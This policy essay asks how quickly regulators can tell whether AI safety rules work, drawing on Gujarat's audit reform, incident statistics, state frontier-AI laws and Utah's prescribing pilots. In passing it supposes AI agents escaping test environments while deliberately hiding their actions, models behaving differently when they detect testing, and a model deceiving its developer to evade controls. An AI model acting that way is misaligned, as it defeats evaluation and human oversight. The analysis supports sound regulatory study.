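When a rule has a realistic risk of backfiring, it may also be better to rewrite it than to drop it. A legislature worried about weak standards for specialists could set standards for developers too, and a repair deadline could allow time for testing. If changes like these raised the bottom of U's range from −30% to −5%, U would avert 42.5 units on average and its largest regret would be 45. U would then be better than K by both measures, though it could still do harm.

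## Whether regulators can learn the effects in time

A government that adopts Policy U without knowing whether it helps can still correct a mistake if it finds out soon enough. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat learned soon enough whether a reform of pollution audits worked. That reform is also the closest precedent for reforming how evaluators test AI models.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

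Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factories originally chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably making up their figures.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

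1. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors.

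Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the fall as 28%. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

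The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, so an official who looked only at that share would have thought the reform had failed to reduce pollution.

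Because the experiment tested the four changes as a package, it could not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI evaluators have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and Gujarat tested the remedies people have proposed for them, such as payment from a common fund and assignment by the state. The experiment is also unusual in following a reform from honest reports to less harm. But the plants had good reason to expect penalties, since the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. AI regulators have no comparable record, so developers might respond less to an honest report.

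Checking an AI evaluator is also harder than checking a plant auditor. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditors, typically about ten days later. Two AI evaluators could disagree because they wrote different instructions or because the developer had updated the model between their tests. Developers would therefore have to keep an unchanged copy of each version tested. Even then, both evaluators could get misleading results if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. The plants could similarly run more cleanly on the day of an audit, because they knew when the auditors were coming.

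The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. Suppose there are six, and a lottery puts three of them under a new audit system. Even if those three were then the safest, this would happen by luck 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Any weaker result would be inconclusive.

Officials could get more data by assigning individual audits, rather than whole companies, to the old or new system. To reliably detect a fall in false reports like Gujarat's, from 29% to about 5%, they would need to check about 58 audits, half under each system. This would take nearly ten years if six developers each had one audit a year, or about two years if each developer released five models a year and every model was audited.

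Gujarat took six years to go from experiment to statewide policy. The new audits began in 2009. According to 3ie, which funded the research, the regulator approved changes to its system in 2012. Software began assigning auditors at random across the state in March 2015. That was soon enough for textile plants, but AI models change within months.

### How long it takes to confirm an effect

The time needed to confirm that a rule works depends mostly on how often the harm occurs. This time is simple to calculate if incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, because the square root of the number of incidents in any period then has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the average.

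Suppose regulators know that *m* incidents would occur on average over some period without a rule, and the rule halves them. The difference between the square roots is

√*m* − √(*m*/2) = 0.293 × √*m*.

Regulators want an 80% chance of recognising a rule that works and no more than a 5% chance of approving a useless one. The difference must then be about 2.49 standard deviations (1.645 for the 5% limit plus 0.842 for the 80% chance), which is 1.243. So √*m* must be 1.243 / 0.293, or 4.24, and *m* is about 18.

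If catastrophes would otherwise happen once every ten years, regulators would have to wait 180 years to expect 18 of them, whereas they could expect 18 incidents in about nine weeks if there were 100 a year.

| | One catastrophe every ten years | 100 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rule prevents half | 180 years | 9 weeks |
| The rule prevents half, but nobody knows the original rate | 360 years before the rule and 360 after | 19 weeks before and 19 after |
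| The rule prevents 14% | about 2,900 years | about 3 years |

The last row uses the success rate from the earlier example of a law that adds a little to the testing developers already do. Three years is a long time in AI. Suppose there would be 100 incidents a year without the rule, and developers replace their models every six months. Regulators who want a separate answer for each generation can then reliably detect the rule's effect only if it prevents about a third or more of those incidents.

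Even if regulators accepted weaker evidence, tolerating a 20% chance of approving a useless rule and a 40% chance of missing a good one, they would need about 35 years to assess a rule against catastrophes that happen once a decade on average. If the rule prevented every catastrophe, 30 years would still have to pass without one before the chance of going that long by luck fell to 5%.

Common incidents can also take longer to assess than shown in the table. If a single software flaw typically causes five incidents at once, the assessment takes 47 weeks instead of nine. If people use AI twice as much while a rule halves the incidents per use, the number of incidents stays the same and the rule appears to have no effect.

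### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Regulators would like to learn about catastrophes from smaller incidents, such as the escapes from test environments and other containment failures that four organisations disclosed in the summer of 2026 (LawAI 2026). They can do so only if the smaller incidents have the same causes as catastrophes and the rule acts on those causes.

Suppose AI agents escape from test environments 100 times a year. In 90 cases someone misconfigured the network, and in 10 the agent deliberately hides what it is doing. Only the hidden escapes could lead to a catastrophe. A rule that improves network settings prevents 50 of the 90 escapes caused by misconfiguration and none of the hidden ones. Within about nine weeks regulators would have good evidence that the rule reduces escapes, although it does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

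A different rule prevents eight of the ten hidden escapes, which reduces the chance of catastrophe by 80%. Total escapes fall by only 8%, so regulators would need more than nine years to confirm the improvement from the total. If they counted hidden escapes separately, they could detect it in about six months. Small incidents can therefore be a useful guide if investigators record how each one happened.

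Some catastrophes may have no smaller version that regulators can count. People who use AI for fraud have different aims and skills from someone trying to start a pandemic, so a fall in fraud is weak evidence that a rule would stop a biological attack.

### Comparing California, New York and Illinois

American states have often learned from each other's laws, and three of them now regulate frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

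The three laws are a poor experiment, however, because each applies to any frontier developer whose models people in the state can use, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. A developer in California or London therefore has to comply with all three. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a single governance framework designed to satisfy all three states.

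The laws are also becoming more alike. New York's originally differed a great deal from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. If Congress adopts such standards, even less variation will remain.

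Unlike the others, Illinois will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the full audits go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while the public gets redacted summaries. Officials could compare each audit with what the same developer had disclosed under California's law. If the audits regularly revealed problems that developers had left out, this would be good evidence that audits improve reporting, even with only a few companies.

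It would not show that audits make models safer. The audits also start late, so if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, the first ones may cover systems very different from those the legislators had in mind.

### Staged permission

Regulators can also let a company use AI on a small scale, check the results and then relax supervision. Utah is doing this with an app from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, and then checks at least 10% each month. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels.

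Another Utah pilot sets numerical conditions for moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the company Legion's AI, which renews prescriptions, to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI whose true agreement rate was 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

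These conditions are good at detecting common errors but not rare ones. If one prescription in 10,000 caused serious harm, there would be only a 12% chance of seeing at least one case in the first 1,250. Agreement with doctors also doesn't prove that the AI is right, since both can make the same mistake. To find out whether patients do better with the AI, the state would need to compare them with similar patients who see a doctor. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, says that companies report data such as patient numbers and any outcomes they observe, but he does not mention a comparison group.

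Staged permission is harder to apply to frontier models, because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are very rare. If one user in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, there is a 0.5% chance that the first 500 users include one. A company that replaces its model halfway through the stages has to restart them or assume that the new version is as safe as the old one. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot go back to an earlier stage.

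Even so, a small pilot can improve the next one. Utah's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions. The state dropped two drugs from that pilot's list, and Nolla met the board before getting permission. A doctor chosen by the board now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Random inspection

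The random repeat inspections in Gujarat discouraged auditors from lying and gave researchers an unbiased measure of how often auditors lied. Inspections prompted by complaints cannot provide such a measure, because they concentrate on cases that already look suspicious.

Random inspection also partly avoids the problem of having few AI companies, because even one developer has thousands of test runs and incident records. If inspectors check 300 of a developer's test records at random and find that it reported all of them accurately, they can be 95% confident that it misreports fewer than 1% of its tests. Inspectors need a complete list to sample from, though, because a developer could leave embarrassing tests off it.

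Whether inspection deters false reports depends on the penalty. A company that gains $10 million from a false report and has a 20% chance of being caught can expect to profit unless the fine is at least $50 million. Inspectors also need access to records held abroad. A state can make this access a condition of selling in its market, but that has no effect on a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no staff or property in the state.

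### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Nolla's permission in Utah, for instance, lasts one year, and the state can renew it for two more. By contrast, a draft federal bill released in June 2026 would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Such a pause would stop researchers from learning what the blocked laws would have done.

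An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but it does not give them evidence. Suppose a rule against once-a-decade catastrophes expires after three years. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 74% if the rule does nothing and 86% if it halves the danger. After three years without a catastrophe, a legislator who began with even odds between these possibilities should put only a 54% chance on the rule halving the danger. The result of the review would then depend mostly on whether the law lapses or continues by default.

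Sunset clauses therefore make more sense for rules against common harms, where a few years can be enough to show whether a rule works. They can still distort the result, because a company that expects a law to expire may put off expensive changes. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar problem in Gujarat, where auditors knew that the experiment would last only two years and so had less reason to protect their place in it.

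### Forecasts that depend on a rule

All of these methods produce results only after a rule or pilot has begun. Forecasters can give an answer earlier by estimating how much harm will occur if a rule passes and if it does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel did something similar when it estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards.

The difference between two such forecasts may not equal the rule's effect, because legislators are more likely to pass a rule when the danger looks serious. Suppose calm and alarming years are equally common, and a rule halves the chance of a major cyberattack in either kind of year.

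| | Calm year | Alarming year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule passes | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of an attack without the rule | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of an attack with the rule | 1% | 10% |

The overall chance of an attack is 9% if the rule passes, because the year is then probably an alarming one, and 5.3% if it fails, because the year is then probably calm. Correct forecasts of both numbers would therefore make the rule seem to increase the danger, even though the rule halves it.

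Organisers can reduce this bias by asking for forecasts just before the vote, when forecasters and legislators have much the same information. Assigning the rule by lottery would remove the bias. If a government drew lots to decide which hospitals had to adopt a security standard first, forecasters could predict the difference between those hospitals and the rest without guessing at legislators' reasons.

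The forecasts are also hard to check. A rule either passes or fails, so nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened otherwise. For catastrophes, even the other forecast may go unscored for decades. Forecasts of how companies will respond to a rule are easier to check in time.

### What laws would have to record

To measure a rule's effect, officials need to know how often incidents happened before it began. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, but the requirements that developers report incidents and commission audits both start in January 2028. The state will therefore have no mandatory incident reports of its own from before the audits. It could use California's reports as a baseline, since the two laws cover largely the same developers.

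Officials also need to know how much people use each model, to tell a safer model from a less popular one. Casper and colleagues include regular reports on the use and effects of released models among their 15 goals. National Law Review's summary of the Illinois law lists reports on a model's intended uses but none on how heavily people use it. Companies in Utah's pilots, by contrast, must report how many patients they serve or how many renewals their AI accepts and refuses. Nolla must also report harmful reactions within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review*.

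The frontier laws focus on severe outcomes. California's law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Reports on such events alone would be far too rare to show whether the law works. The state laws also cover some warning signs, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. To learn from these, officials would need each report to give the cause, the exact version of the model and whether a safeguard had failed. They would also need reports of near misses, in which a safeguard worked.

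California can still settle some of this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and that early decisions, such as how officials sort incident reports, will shape its approach for years. The state could also ask developers how many tasks each model carries out per month. Reporting this would take them little work, because they already keep such figures for billing, but the count would not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.
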